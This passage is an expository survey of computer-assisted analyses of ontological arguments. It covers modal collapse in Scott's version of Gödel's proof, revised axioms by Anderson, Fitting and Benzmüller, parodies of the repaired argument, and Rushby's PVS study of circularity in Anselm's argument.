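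The collapse also gives necessary existence to everything that exists, although A5 was meant to credit God with it as a rare distinction. Under Scott's definition, a thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, it is necessary that something has that essence. An existing pebble has each of its own essences, so something has them, and by the collapse it is necessary that something does. The pebble therefore has necessary existence, and the same reasoning applies to everything else that exists.

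The meaning of "positive" changes too. A God-like being has only positive properties, and it has the property of being such that φ whenever φ is true. So for every true sentence φ, being such that φ is a positive property. Kovač states this as a theorem and describes it as collapsing positivity to being. The result is hard to reconcile with the moral and aesthetic sense that Gödel gave the word, since it makes being such that an earthquake destroyed Lisbon a positive property.

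Many critics object most strongly to the consequences for human choice. If everything that happens is necessary, nobody could have acted differently. In *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019), Benzmüller and Fuenmayor note that one might conclude from the collapse that everything is determined, or that there is no free will.

Scott's axioms are consistent, even though they imply that every truth is necessary. They imply that if it rained today, it necessarily rained, and that if it was dry, it was necessarily dry, but they don't imply which of these happened. Gödel's manuscript axioms are inconsistent, so they imply both that it rained and that it did not.

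The collapse holds automatically in the model with one world and one being. We can enlarge that model so that its single world contains everything that actually exists, with all the actual facts about rain, pebbles and people. If we then choose any existing being and count a property as positive exactly when that being has it, all five of Scott's axioms are true. The axioms are therefore consistent with every ordinary fact about what exists or what happened, and conflict only with the belief that some of it could have been otherwise.

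### Is the argument unsound?

The collapse seems to show that Scott's argument has a false premise and is therefore unsound. Suppose it rained today but might not have. Then φ → □φ is false when φ is "it rained today". Valid reasoning never leads from truths to a falsehood, so at least one assumption behind the collapse is false.

Those assumptions are the five axioms, the modal logic and comprehension. The proof shows that they can't all be true if anything is contingent, but it doesn't identify which one is false. Critics have blamed different assumptions. Sobel proposed deleting A5, Petr Hájek weakening the modal logic, and Koons restricting comprehension.

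The proof that a God-like being necessarily exists uses all five axioms and symmetry, so if any of those is false, the argument for God is unsound. But Koons observes that the proof doesn't seem to need comprehension in its general form. If the only false assumption is that "being such that it rained today" is a property, Sobel's derivation fails at step 3 and the argument for God may survive.

Calling the argument unsound therefore requires two further premises, that some truths are contingent and that properties include the odd ones Sobel used. Most people find the first far more credible than any of Gödel's axioms. It seems obvious that today could have been dry, but hardly anyone has a firm opinion on whether, for every property, either it or its negation is positive but not both. Still, both premises have met serious opposition, and Gödel himself may have rejected the first.

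### Did Gödel want the collapse?

Kovač argues that Gödel most probably intended the result. The best evidence is a note from the 1950s in which Gödel discussed the principle that a thing has all its properties necessarily. He wrote that one could prove God's existence by assuming this principle, but he called that "der schlechte Weg", the bad way. He thought the principle should instead follow from God's existence. Sobel's derivation uses this order, with a proof that a God-like being exists followed by a proof that every truth is necessary.

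Kovač also quotes Gödel's remark that "the positive and the true sentences are the same, for different reasons". This closely matches the theorem that the property of being such that φ is positive exactly when φ is true. Gödel's views on time support the same conclusion. He showed that general relativity allows rotating universes in which a traveller could visit the past, and concluded that time does not objectively pass. If so, no possibilities remain to be realised in the future.

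Sobel partly came to accept this reading. In correspondence with Kovač in 2004, he conceded that Gödel, at least in 1956, "was easy" with the idea of modal collapse, and two years later he wrote that there was strong evidence that Gödel welcomed it. Benzmüller and Scott also think it reasonable to assume that Gödel saw the collapse as a much desired consequence. But Robert Adams, who examined the same notes in the 1990s, suggested that Gödel believed everything to be necessary and called his own suggestion "somewhat speculative". Kanckos and Lethen report that scholars have reached no consensus on Gödel's views.

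Some reasons for believing that every truth is necessary do not depend on Gödel. Baruch Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that nothing in nature is contingent, because everything follows from God's nature. Sobel's *Logic and Theism* describes the style of Gödel's proof as "Spinozistic but formal", since, like the *Ethics*, it derives theorems from definitions and axioms.

Leibniz's Principle of Sufficient Reason, which holds that every truth has an explanation, gives another reason to think that every truth is necessary. Suppose an explanation must entail what it explains. Then a necessary truth can't explain the conjunction of all contingent truths, because whatever a necessary truth entails is itself necessary. A contingent truth would already be part of the conjunction, so it would have to help explain itself. If no contingent truth can do that, the conjunction has no explanation,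 and the principle can hold only if there are no contingent truths. Leibniz tried to avoid this conclusion.

In *Sobel's Acid Bath for Theism*, a review of Sobel's book, Craig suggests several ways to avoid this conclusion. There may be no such thing as the conjunction of all contingent truths. An explanation may not have to entail what it explains, so God's reasons could explain the choice of a world without making it inevitable. Or the conjunction may be true just because each of its parts is. Craig also points out that one can adopt a weaker principle, for example that every contingently existing thing has an explanation. The argument for collapse therefore persuades only someone who accepts the principle in its strongest form.

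Gödel wrote that by the Principle of Sufficient Reason the world must have a cause, and that this cause must be "necessity in itself". Kovač builds on this by rewriting Gödel's proof in a logic that replaces "φ is necessary" with "t is a cause of φ", where t is a term that shows how the cause is put together. Sobel's theorem then becomes the claim that every truth has a cause, and its proof constructs a term for that cause. This claim is much less troubling to someone who already believes in sufficient reasons, as Gödel may have.

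The most recent defence is Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller's *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse* (2026). A1 makes the collection of positive properties as large as possible without including both a property and its negation. They argue that the revisions designed to avoid collapse give up this maximality in some models, leaving a smaller God than Gödel had in mind. They also deny that the collapse rules out free will. In their view, determinism threatens freedom only if the world is limited, whereas Gödel's single world is absolutely infinite and contains every possibility. They cite a conversation in which Gödel told the mathematician Rudy Rucker that free will does not contradict knowing in advance exactly what one will do.

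This is more convincing as an account of Gödel's outlook than as a defence of the axioms. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller acknowledge that the axioms permit an infinite structure but do not require one, and that the intended infinity is still difficult to express in formal logic. A world containing a single pebble satisfies every axiom and has the maximality they describe. In addition, Gödel's remark to Rucker is about whether a free action can be predictable, which is a different question from whether the person could have done otherwise.

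If Gödel did not want the collapse, his axioms misformalise his theory, because they imply something he did not mean. If he did want it, they may express his theory correctly, and the question is whether the theory is true. In either case, someone who is sure that today could have been dry will reject at least one of the assumptions.

### Blaming comprehension

Koons agrees with Sobel that the collapse is a disaster, but he thinks Gödel's axioms are not to blame. He would restrict "property" to a thing's intrinsic properties, those it has because of its own internal constitution. Being spherical is intrinsic to a marble, but being such that it rained today is not, so the derivation can no longer use step 3.

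The restriction has to leave enough properties for the rest of the argument to work. A1 requires the negation of an intrinsic property to be intrinsic, and the definition of a God-like being requires any conjunction of intrinsic properties, even an infinite one, to be intrinsic too. Koons finds both assumptions plausible. Being God-like is then intrinsic because it is a conjunction of intrinsic properties. So is necessary existence, which he analyses as lacking certain intrinsic properties. He also describes an alternative in which "property" covers only natural kinds, with similar results.

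Part of the collapse remains, because God still has every intrinsic property necessarily. Koons asks how such a God could know or care about events that might not have happened, such as the tsunami that had recently struck South Asia. Medieval theologians answered that God's knowledge of the world involves no change within God. Koons concedes that this view is counterintuitive, even paradoxical, but replies that it is a standard form of theism, so it would be strange to hold it against an argument for God.

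Another drawback of the restriction is that it blocks the proof that there is at most one God-like being, because that proof uses the property of being identical to a particular being, which is not intrinsic. Koons would need a separate argument for uniqueness, for instance that there could not be two all-powerful beings.

The proposal faces difficulties as an interpretation of Gödel. Koons himself mentions that Gödel, in an essay on Bertrand Russell's logic, endorsed a general principle of comprehension. Kanckos and Lethen found more direct evidence in Gödel's earlier versions of the ontological proof. The version from 1952 and 1953 includes a theorem that the existence of a God-like being is itself a positive property, which is a "property" of the same odd kind as being such that it rained today. Such properties had disappeared from Gödel's notes by 1970, so he may have changed his mind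 or simply no longer needed them.

A repair doesn't have to be what Gödel intended, so none of this counts against the restriction as a repair. The restriction still needs checking, but the Isabelle version of the argument has full comprehension built in, so it can't show whether the proof works without it. Benzmüller and Scott list a computer study of the argument in logics without full comprehension as future work.

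Koons thinks the argument fails even if the collapse is avoided, because of A5, which makes necessary existence a positive property. He assumes that everything has an essence and shows that a thing has necessary existence exactly when all its properties are necessarily instantiated. Suppose that some positive property is possibly uninstantiated. Anything with necessary existence would have to lack that property. But by A1 and A2, a positive property can't imply the lack of another positive property, so necessary existence would not be positive and A5 would be false.

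A5 is therefore true only if, for every positive property, it is necessary that something has it. Being God-like is one of those properties, so Koons concludes that we have no reason to accept A5 unless we already know that God exists necessarily. His objection applies whether or not the axioms lead to collapse, so even a complete answer to Sobel would not answer it.

### Testing axioms by their consequences

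People usually use a proof checker to confirm that a desired theorem follows from a set of axioms. Sobel asked what else follows from Gödel's axioms, and found a consequence that most people already had good reason to think false. His method works for any set of axioms.

A consistency check would not have exposed this problem, because Scott's axioms are consistent. A better test is to add a well-established fact to the axioms and check whether the enlarged set is still consistent. Scott's axioms fail this test in S5, because they contradict the statement "it rained today, but it might not have", which nearly everyone would accept on a rainy day.

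An automated prover can search the enlarged set for a contradiction while Nitpick searches for a model of the set. If both fail, whether the set is consistent remains unknown.

Somebody still has to think of the right fact to add. Sobel took a result that the argument needs for one particular sentence and asked whether it holds for every sentence. Benzmüller and Scott used provers to explore a wider range of consequences. They confirmed, for example, that being identical to oneself is a positive property and that any two essences of a thing necessarily belong to the same beings. Neither result would trouble a defender of the argument, but the same experiments also confirmed modal collapse.

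The test can refute a set of axioms but can't establish that they are true. Axioms have infinitely many consequences, so a search can miss the objectionable ones. Sobel published his theorem about seventeen years after Scott's version began circulating, although the derivation takes only eight short steps given T2 and T3.

The test also depends on a judgement about which consequences are unacceptable, and an ontological argument can't avoid collapse altogether. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo point out that any version that proves "if there is a God-like being, then necessarily there is one" has a collapse for "there is a God-like being" and for every logically equivalent sentence. Defenders of the argument want this much collapse because they use it to get from a possible God to a necessary one. Anyone testing a new version therefore has to choose a sentence that both sides agree should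 stay contingent, such as "it is raining today", rather than one about the existence of God.

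## Revised axioms that avoid the collapse

Step 5 of Sobel's derivation goes from the fact that it rained today to the conclusion that it necessarily rained today. This step depends on T2, and therefore on A1 and A4. If it rained today, A1 makes the property of being such that it rained today positive, and A4 makes it positive in every accessible world.

C. Anthony Anderson (1990), Melvin Fitting (2002) and Benzmüller (2020) each revised the axioms so that step 5 fails but one can still prove that a God-like being necessarily exists. Anderson weakened A1, Fitting changed what "positive" applies to, and Benzmüller dropped A4 and much else.

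### Anderson's neutral properties

Under A1, a property and its negation are never both positive, and at least one of them always is. Anderson kept the first claim and dropped the second, so a property can be neutral, meaning that neither it nor its negation is positive. Being left-handed, for example, could be neutral.

With this change alone, the axioms no longer prove that a God-like being necessarily exists, as Benzmüller and Fuenmayor confirmed by computer in *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*. Anderson therefore changed two definitions as well:

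- **God-like:** G(x) ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) ↔ □φ(x)). The properties that a God-like being has necessarily are exactly the positive ones.
- **Essence:** φ ess x ↔ ∀ψ(□ψ(x) ↔ □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y))). An essence of x necessarily implies exactly the properties that x has necessarily.

A2 to A5 keep their wording, but A3 and A5 now make different claims, because "God-like" and "necessary existence" have new meanings.

*Gödel's Property Abstraction Operator and Possibilism* (Goldman, 2014) sets out the new proof in S5. T1 still holds because its proof needs only the half of A1 that Anderson kept. For T2, suppose x is God-like. If x has ψ necessarily, then ψ is positive, and by A4 it is positive in every accessible world, so every God-like being there has it. Conversely, if being God-like necessarily implies ψ, then ψ is positive by A2 and A3, so x has ψ necessarily. Being God-like is therefore an essence of x, and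 the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Sobel's first four steps still work, so the God-like being g has the property of being such that it rained today. Step 5 fails because g's essence implies only the properties that g has necessarily, and nothing shows that g has this one necessarily. If it could have been dry today, the property is neutral.

Restoring the second half of A1 would bring the collapse back even under the new definitions. Either the property of being such that it rained today or its negation would then be positive, and g would have the positive one necessarily. Since it did rain, g has the first property, so that would be the positive one, and it would have rained necessarily.

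Nitpick found a counterexample with two worlds and one being to modal collapse under Anderson's axioms. In one model of this size, which is easy to check by hand, each world is accessible from itself and from the other, it rains in only one of them, and the same being exists in both. Properties can differ only in the worlds where the being has them, so there are four possible properties. Only the property that the being has in both worlds is positive. The being is then God-like in both worlds, all of Anderson's axioms hold, and the rain is contingent.

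Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), note as a drawback that the new definition allows distinct God-like beings that differ only in neutral properties. This can happen only if "being identical to g", where g is a God-like being, doesn't count as a property. If it does, g has it necessarily, so it is positive and every God-like being must have it.

### Fitting's sets of things

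Fitting's book *Types, Tableaus, and Gödel's God* distinguishes a property's intension from its extension. The intension is its meaning, which picks out a set of things in each world. The extension is the set it picks out in one particular world. "Being the tallest person" has one intension, but its extension contains different people in different worlds.

In Scott's version, P applies to intensions, whereas Fitting applies it to extensions, so that "positive" describes sets of things. Both halves of A1 remain, so exactly one of a set and its complement is positive. A God-like being is one that belongs to every positive set, and the definition of essence changes in the same way.

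On a rainy day, the extension of "being such that it rained today" is the set of all things, which includes g. Step 5 was supposed to show that God-like beings in every accessible world have this property. It now shows only that, in every accessible world, every member of the set of actually God-like things is also in the set of all things. This is true whether or not it rained in that world, so we can't conclude anything about rain in other worlds.

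Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2017), in *Types, Tableaus and Gödel's God in Isabelle/HOL*, verified that the conclusion follows from the axioms in both Fitting's and Anderson's versions. In their later paper, Nitpick again found a countermodel to the collapse with only two worlds and one being, this time under Fitting's axioms, in both KB and S5.

Fitting's counterpart of A3 assumes more than Scott's A3. It makes the set of God-like things positive in every world. By A1 and A2, the empty set can't be positive, so the set has at least one member in every world, though that member may not exist there. Scott's A3, with A1 and A2, implies only that a God-like being is possible. Someone who grants that being God-like would be good has no reason yet to grant that the set of God-like things has a member.

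### Benzmüller's three axioms

The most drastic revision comes from Benzmüller, in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020). It keeps Scott's definition of a God-like being but drops essence, necessary existence, A1, A4 and A5. The simplest version has three axioms:

1. Being different from oneself is not a positive property.
2. If φ is positive and everything that has φ also has ψ, then ψ is positive.
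3. Being God-like is a positive property.

The proof is short. If nothing had some positive property φ, then "everything that has φ is different from itself" would be true, because there would be nothing to make it false. Being different from oneself would then be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. So every positive property belongs to something, and by axiom 3 there is a God-like being. The axioms hold in every world, so every world has a God-like being, and one therefore exists necessarily.

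This proof works in K, which places no condition on accessibility. But the same axioms don't prove in K that a God-like being is possible, because K allows worlds from which no world is accessible. In such a world, everything is necessary and nothing is possible. The logic KT rules out these worlds by requiring every world to be accessible from itself.

Sobel's step 5 fails because T2 is no longer available. On a rainy day, however, the property of being such that it rained today is still positive by axiom 2, because everything has it, including every God-like being. In a dry world nothing has it, so it isn't positive there. Adding A4 back would make the property positive in every accessible world. Something would then have it in each of those worlds, and modal collapse would return.

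Anderson and Benzmüller avoid the collapse in different ways, as the model with one rainy and one dry world shows. The table lists the four properties that the model's single being could have.

| Property | Where the being has it | Where it is positive: Anderson | Where it is positive: Benzmüller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being identical to itself | Both worlds | Both worlds | Both worlds |
| Being such that it rained | Rainy world | Nowhere | Rainy world |
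| Being such that it was dry | Dry world | Nowhere | Dry world |
| Being different from itself | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |

Gödel described a positive property as one "independent of the accidental structure of the world", which fits Anderson's column much better than Benzmüller's. Benzmüller's version also still has one of the unwelcome results of Scott's axioms. In a world where an earthquake has destroyed Lisbon, being such that an earthquake destroyed Lisbon is a positive property.

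Axiom 2 is the source of this trouble. Scott's A2 applies only when φ *necessarily* implies ψ, but axiom 2 also applies when the connection is accidental. If being wise is positive and every wise being happens to have a beard, axiom 2 makes having a beard positive too. Scott's axioms do imply axiom 2, but the proof in *Exploring Simplified Variants of Gödel's Ontological Argument in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller 2026) uses modal collapse, so anyone who rejects the collapse needs another reason to believe the axiom.

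In the 2020 paper, Benzmüller also questions whether this is what Gödel had in mind and allows that the simplifications may go too far. He suggests that one property should perhaps imply another only if the first concept contains the second. Being different from oneself would then no longer imply every property, which would block the short proof. However, one of the early versions that Kanckos and Lethen found in Gödel's notes also does without essence and necessary existence.

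### Ultrafilters

Anderson's and Fitting's revisions look unrelated, but Benzmüller and Fuenmayor found that they have the same effect on a mathematical structure called an ultrafilter.

Take a set with three members, a, b and c. It has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. A filter is a collection of subsets that meets four conditions:

- It contains the whole set.
- It does not contain the empty set.
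- If it contains a subset, it contains every larger subset that includes that one.
- If it contains two subsets, it contains their overlap.

An ultrafilter is a filter that contains, for every subset, either that subset or its complement. The four subsets that contain a, which are {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, form the ultrafilter generated by a. The only other ultrafilters on {a, b, c} are those generated by b and c. The collection of {a, b} and {a, b, c} is a filter but not an ultrafilter, because it contains neither {a} nor its complement {b, c}.

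If each subset stands for a property, and the subsets in the collection are the positive properties, then the ultrafilter condition is the half of A1 that Anderson dropped. The element that generates the ultrafilter has every positive property, so it is God-like. In the smaller filter, a and b both belong to every positive set, so both are God-like. This filter satisfies Benzmüller's three axioms, so those axioms don't imply that there is only one God-like being.

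An Isabelle proof shows that the positive properties in Scott's version form an ultrafilter of intensions, but in Anderson's version they need not. In the table, an ultrafilter would have to contain either the property of being such that it rained or the property of being such that it was dry, and Anderson counts neither as positive.

Benzmüller and Fuenmayor then replaced each property with a fixed version, "being one of the things that actually have it". In the rainy world, everything has the property of being such that it rained, so that property's fixed version is "being one of all the things there are". The being has this fixed version in both worlds, which makes it positive under Anderson's axioms. The properties whose fixed versions are positive do form an ultrafilter, and in this model they are the properties in Benzmüller's column. Fitting's positive sets also form an ultrafilter.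 Anderson's and Fitting's revisions thus both keep an ultrafilter of extensions without requiring one of intensions.

Benzmüller also used this result to simplify the argument. Since Scott's axioms imply that the positive properties form an ultrafilter, he assumed this directly and found that A1, A4 and A5 became unnecessary. Further experiments showed that assuming a filter was enough.

In *Demodalising Gödel's God?* Benzmüller calls the collapse an intrinsic feature of any argument that treats the positive properties as an ultrafilter generated by God. The 2020 experiments indicate that the collapse also requires the ultrafilter to be the same in every world. Nitpick found a model with two worlds in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, generated by a God-like being, but some truths are contingent. The ultrafilter differs between the two worlds, so A4 is false.

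### Do the revisions describe a smaller God?

Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller object that all three revisions describe a smaller God, since each has models in which the positive properties lack the maximality of an ultrafilter. They hold that describing Gödel's God requires the axioms Benzmüller dropped, even though the existence proof does not need them.

In the small model, Anderson's God has one positive property, while an ultrafilter would give two. The missing property is either being such that it rained or being such that it was dry. A being does not seem any less great because such a property is neutral. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller also quote a note in which Gödel allows that one "need not" assume that either φ or ¬φ is always positive, which weakens their case. Gödel seems to have considered Anderson's weaker axiom and found it sufficient for at least one form of the argument.

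If the positive properties are maximal and the same in every world, a God-like being exists in every world, and "being such that it rained" counts as a property, then modal collapse follows. A defender of the argument who wants both maximality and contingency has to give up one of the other assumptions.

### Parodies of the repaired argument

The monk Gaunilo objected to Anselm that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. In *Gödel's Ontological Proof Revisited* (1996), Anderson and Gettings considered how far a similar objection defeats Anderson's version. They mention the danger of also proving that there are "near-perfect, but defective, demi-gods".

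In *Godelian Ontological Arguments* (1996), Oppy built parodies of this kind. Michael Gettings replied that they failed, and in *Response to Gettings* (2000) Oppy agreed, "more or less", and corrected one of them. Suppose that the positive properties are necessary existence, unlimited power, unlimited knowledge, perfect goodness and being the sole creator, together with whatever follows from them. A second list omits goodness, and the properties on it are called positive\*. The properties that a God-like\* being has necessarily are exactly the positive\* ones, and being God-like\* is itself on the second list, as A3 requires.

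Anderson's proof then works just as well with "positive\*" in place of "positive", so a God-like\* being necessarily exists. This being isn't necessarily good, so it isn't God-like. There can't be two sole creators, so at least one of the two arguments has a false premise. Oppy claims only that an atheist or agnostic has no more reason to accept the original axioms than the parody's, not that the parody's axioms are true.

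Anderson's repair makes such parodies easier to build. Scott's A1 requires anyone who takes goodness off the list of positive properties to add its negation, but Anderson's weaker axiom allows both to be left off.

Pruss (2009) defends versions of the argument with weaker premises than Anderson's and argues that they avoid Oppy's parodies. In *A Gödelian Ontological Argument Defended*, Pruss considers the further axiom that if a property is positive, then having it essentially is not negative. This axiom is incompatible with Oppy's 1996 parody but apparently compatible with Gödel's axioms, so it might separate the original argument from that parody. However, a sceptic would also have to be persuaded of the new axiom.

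Other objections have nothing to do with the collapse. Koons thinks Anderson's changes were unnecessary and left the real flaw, A5, in place. He tried replacing A5 with the axiom that if a property is positive, so is having it necessarily. He finds this more plausible, but concedes that it too presupposes that something necessarily has each positive property. Oppy objects similarly to A3, because a sceptic may hold that being God-like is positive only if something is God-like. Gustafsson (2020), in *A patch to the possibility part of Gödel's Ontological Proof*, argues that Gödel's proof of T1 relies on implausible assumptions about value, and offers a different proof.

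### Axioms adjusted to pass a test

Each repair removes a consequence that most people consider false. This is progress, because anyone who believes that some truths are contingent had a decisive reason to reject Scott's assumptions taken together, and that reason doesn't apply to the repaired axioms. But avoiding the collapse doesn't show that the repaired axioms are true, or even likely.

A test provides evidence for a set of axioms only if false axioms might have failed it. Suppose a set of axioms has a 50% chance of being true, and a false set would have a 60% chance of implying something absurd such as modal collapse. If the set turns out not to imply it, the chance that the axioms are true rises to about 71%. If someone instead keeps changing the axioms until the collapse disappears, the final set is certain to pass whether or not it is true, so passing does not raise its chance of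 being true.

Anderson knew in advance that his axioms had to prove that God exists and avoid the collapse. Weakening A1 avoided the collapse but broke the proof, which the new definitions then restored. People who formalise an argument can also choose definitions that give the result they want. *Theory FittingProof*, a file in the Isabelle version of Fitting's argument, records that some of the definitions could be read in several ways. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose readings that made the argument valid and assumed that Fitting had intended them. This is charitable, but it makes the successful check weak evidence that Fitting's text was free of errors.

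A repair is more convincing when it has an independent justification. Anderson's weaker A1 has one, since left-handedness seemed neutral before anyone worried about modal collapse. But that justification depends on what "positive" means. If it means "characteristic of a perfect being", we would expect some properties to be neutral. If it means "compatible with being perfect", one of the readings Koons considers, then left-handedness and its negation could both be positive, and Anderson kept the wrong half of A1. The new definition of "God-like" has less independent support, and axiom 2 in Benzmüller's version has hardly any.

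Repaired axioms can also gain support by passing tests that played no part in the repair. Oppy's parodies were such a test for Anderson's axioms, published six years earlier, and whether the axioms passed is still disputed. Benzmüller's axioms avoid modal collapse but do badly when tested on which properties they make positive when it is raining.

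## Anselm's argument in a verification system: circular premises

Axioms can be consistent and avoid modal collapse but still give no reason to believe the conclusion, because one of them may restate it. The clearest example is Anselm's argument, which is almost nine centuries older than Gödel's and can be stated without modal logic. Anselm took God to be something than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that even someone who denies that God exists understands this phrase, so such a thing exists at least in that person's mind. If it existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, the same thing existing in reality. But nothing greater can be conceived, so it must exist in reality too.

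John Rushby, a computer scientist who works on the certification of critical systems, checked this argument in PVS in 2013.

### The axioms and the theorem

Rushby's version is about "beings", which include everything we can think of, real or not. "Really exists" is a property that only some beings have. Neither this property nor "greater than" has a definition, so the assumptions in the table are the only limits on what they can mean. The last column restates the assumptions for Rushby's number model, where "greater than" means "less than" and "really exists" means "is below 4".

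| Label | In words | In the number model |
|---|---|---|
| Trichotomy | Of any two different beings, at least one is greater than the other | Of any two different numbers, one is smaller |
| P1 | There is a being than which none is greater | There is a number than which none is smaller |
| Someone | Some being really exists | Some number is below 4 |
| Reality trumps | Any being that really exists is greater than any being that does not | Any number below 4 is smaller than any number that is not |
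| Theorem | The greatest being really exists | 0 is below 4 |

Let g be the greatest being, and suppose that g does not really exist. Some being really exists, and by "reality trumps" that being is greater than g. But no being is greater than g, so g really exists.

PVS does not accept "the greatest being" until the user has proved that there is exactly one. P1 guarantees at least one. If there were two, trichotomy would make one greater than the other, so there is only one. PVS lists P1, "someone" and "reality trumps" as the axioms behind the theorem, but it lists trichotomy among the definitions, because Rushby built it into the declaration of "greater than". A reader who looked only at the axioms could miss trichotomy, just as a reader of Scott's axioms could miss comprehension.

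Trichotomy allows each of two beings to be greater than the other, so it doesn't require ranking a perfectly just being against a perfectly merciful one, which some critics say nobody can do.

In the number model, the theorem is about 0 and 4 rather than God. The axioms exclude some perverse readings. If "really exists" meant "is blue", "reality trumps" would make every blue thing greater than everything of another colour. Further axioms could exclude the number model too without breaking the proof. But Rushby concludes that the theorem as it stands is compatible with the claim that God exists and does not compel that reading. Even if the greatest being really exists, it might be what Spinoza called "God or Nature" rather than the God of Anselm's prayers.

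### A premise equivalent to the conclusion

Rushby was following a version by two philosophers, but he replaced one of their premises. Oppenheimer and Zalta (1991), in *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, assume trichotomy and two premises:

- **Premise 1:** There is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived.
- **Premise 2:** If that thing does not exist, then something greater than it can be conceived.

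The argument is valid, and *Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL* (Blumson 2026) verifies it in a second proof assistant. In PVS, Rushby left out "conceivable" and stated Premise 2 for all beings, so that for any being that does not really exist, there is a greater one. He credits Paweł Garbacz (2012) with first noticing that Premise 2 makes the argument circular. Given P1 and trichotomy, Premise 2 is equivalent to the conclusion, as a short proof shows. Let g again be the greatest being.

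- **From the premise to the conclusion.** Suppose that g does not really exist. By Premise 2, some being is greater than g, which is impossible. So g really exists.
- **From the conclusion to the premise.** Suppose that g really exists, and take any being x that does not. Then x is not g, so by trichotomy either x is greater than g or g is greater than x. Nothing is greater than g, so g is greater than x. There is therefore a being greater than x, as Premise 2 requires.

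Oppenheimer and Zalta's own wording covers only the greatest thing, g, which makes the second half even shorter. If g exists, then "if g does not exist, something is greater than g" is true because its first part is false.

Oppenheimer and Zalta's *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) had already reported that an automated prover, Prover9, found a proof using only this premise, Premise 2. Garbacz objected that the simplification came from how they had entered the argument. They had named the greatest thing "God" without first proving that there was such a thing, so the proof could assume this. PVS prevents this mistake by requiring the proof first.

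Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, listed this among several mistakes and reported that Prover9 needs all the premises once the mistakes are fixed. They still defend a one-premise argument that they worked out by hand. It uses a rule of their logic that a simple statement about "the greatest thing" is true only if there is such a thing, at least in the mind. Suppose the greatest thing does not exist in reality. Premise 2 then implies that something is greater than the greatest thing. The rule implies that there is such a thing as the greatest thing, but nothing can be greater than it, so this is a contradiction.

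This argument is valid but more directly circular. Premise 2 alone now implies the conclusion, and the conclusion implies Premise 2 because it makes that premise's if-clause false. The two statements are therefore equivalent in Oppenheimer and Zalta's logic.

Rushby's own axioms are not circular. "Someone" and "reality trumps" together imply Premise 2, but the conclusion does not imply "reality trumps". Suppose the only beings are God, a speck of dust, and Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore. God and the speck really exist, God is greater than the other two, and Paul Bunyan is greater than the speck. The conclusion and all the other assumptions are then true, but "reality trumps" is false.

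In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, Rushby (2020) discusses an objection by the philosopher Douglas Walton, who found the premise "reality trumps" implausibly strong because it seems to make a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan. The premise avoids circularity by going well beyond the conclusion, which also makes it harder to believe.

### Tests for begging the question

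An argument begs the question if it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Philosophers mostly discuss this fault in informal arguments, where it can be hard to tell whether two sentences make the same claim. Rushby proposed three criteria that a proof assistant can help apply.

| Criterion | A premise begs the question if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | It is equivalent to the conclusion, given the other premises | Premise 2, given P1 and trichotomy |
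| Weak | It becomes equivalent to the conclusion after a modest addition to the other premises | Premise 2 without trichotomy |
| Indirect | It supplies exactly what a key step of the proof needs, when the steps before it are routine | "Reality trumps" |

The example of weak begging comes from Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter (2015), who read Anselm as speaking of "something", not "the thing", than which there is no greater. Their version doesn't need a unique greatest being, so they drop trichotomy, and the conclusion no longer implies Premise 2. But their axioms then hold even if no being is greater than any other, in which case every being counts as a greatest one. Rushby thinks nobody intends this. Adding that a greatest being is greater than all the others makes the argument circular again. He admits that with enough ingenuity one can always find an addition that produces circularity,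 so a person has to judge whether the addition is innocent.

To test "reality trumps", Rushby gave PVS the other premises of a version of the argument without trichotomy and carried out a few routine steps. He now had a greatest being g and a being r that really exists. He still had to prove that if g does not really exist, then r is greater than g. When he had PVS replace the two names with variables, the result was "reality trumps" with its parts in a different order. The axiom therefore begs the question by his later criterion, though he had preferred it in 2013 because it was not circular.

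Indirect begging is the least convincing of these charges. A proof needs all of its premises, so applying the others first will often leave a gap that the last one fills. Rushby limits the charge to cases where the earlier steps are routine, but he leaves readers to decide what counts as routine. He objects that such a premise looks reverse-engineered, though he accepts that the philosophers who proposed these premises were sincere. A premise that fits the gap exactly can still be true.

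Versions closer to Anselm's text face the same charge. Eder and Ramharter also offer one in which a being is greater than another if it has all the other's great-making properties and at least one more. To support Anselm's step from a being in the mind to the same being in reality, they assume that for any collection of great-making properties, some being has exactly those. Richard Campbell rejects this assumption because the properties may conflict. For example, a perfectly just being gives exactly the punishment deserved, while a perfectly merciful one may give less. In Rushby's simplified form of Campbell's own version, the premise is that for any being that does not really exist, there is one just like it that does. Rushby finds that each premise supplies exactly what its proof needs at the main step.

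### Does every valid argument beg the question?

Eder and Ramharter think the accusation makes no sense. The conclusion of a valid argument is always contained in its premises, so it is odd to complain about finding it there. "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat", they write. Rushby agrees, but points out that they also want the conclusion to be hidden, since by their own account an argument is interesting only if someone could accept its premises without already seeing that the conclusion follows. His criteria are meant to identify where the conclusion is hidden in the premises. If a definition and some rearrangement are enough to uncover it, he considers it badly hidden.

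Some valid arguments pass the strict criterion, including the toaster argument, even though its premises are absurd. It passes because neither premise follows from the conclusion and the other premise. Even if every toaster is made of gold and can travel through time, a gold ring might not be able to. And if everything made of gold can travel through time and so can every toaster, toasters could still be made of steel.

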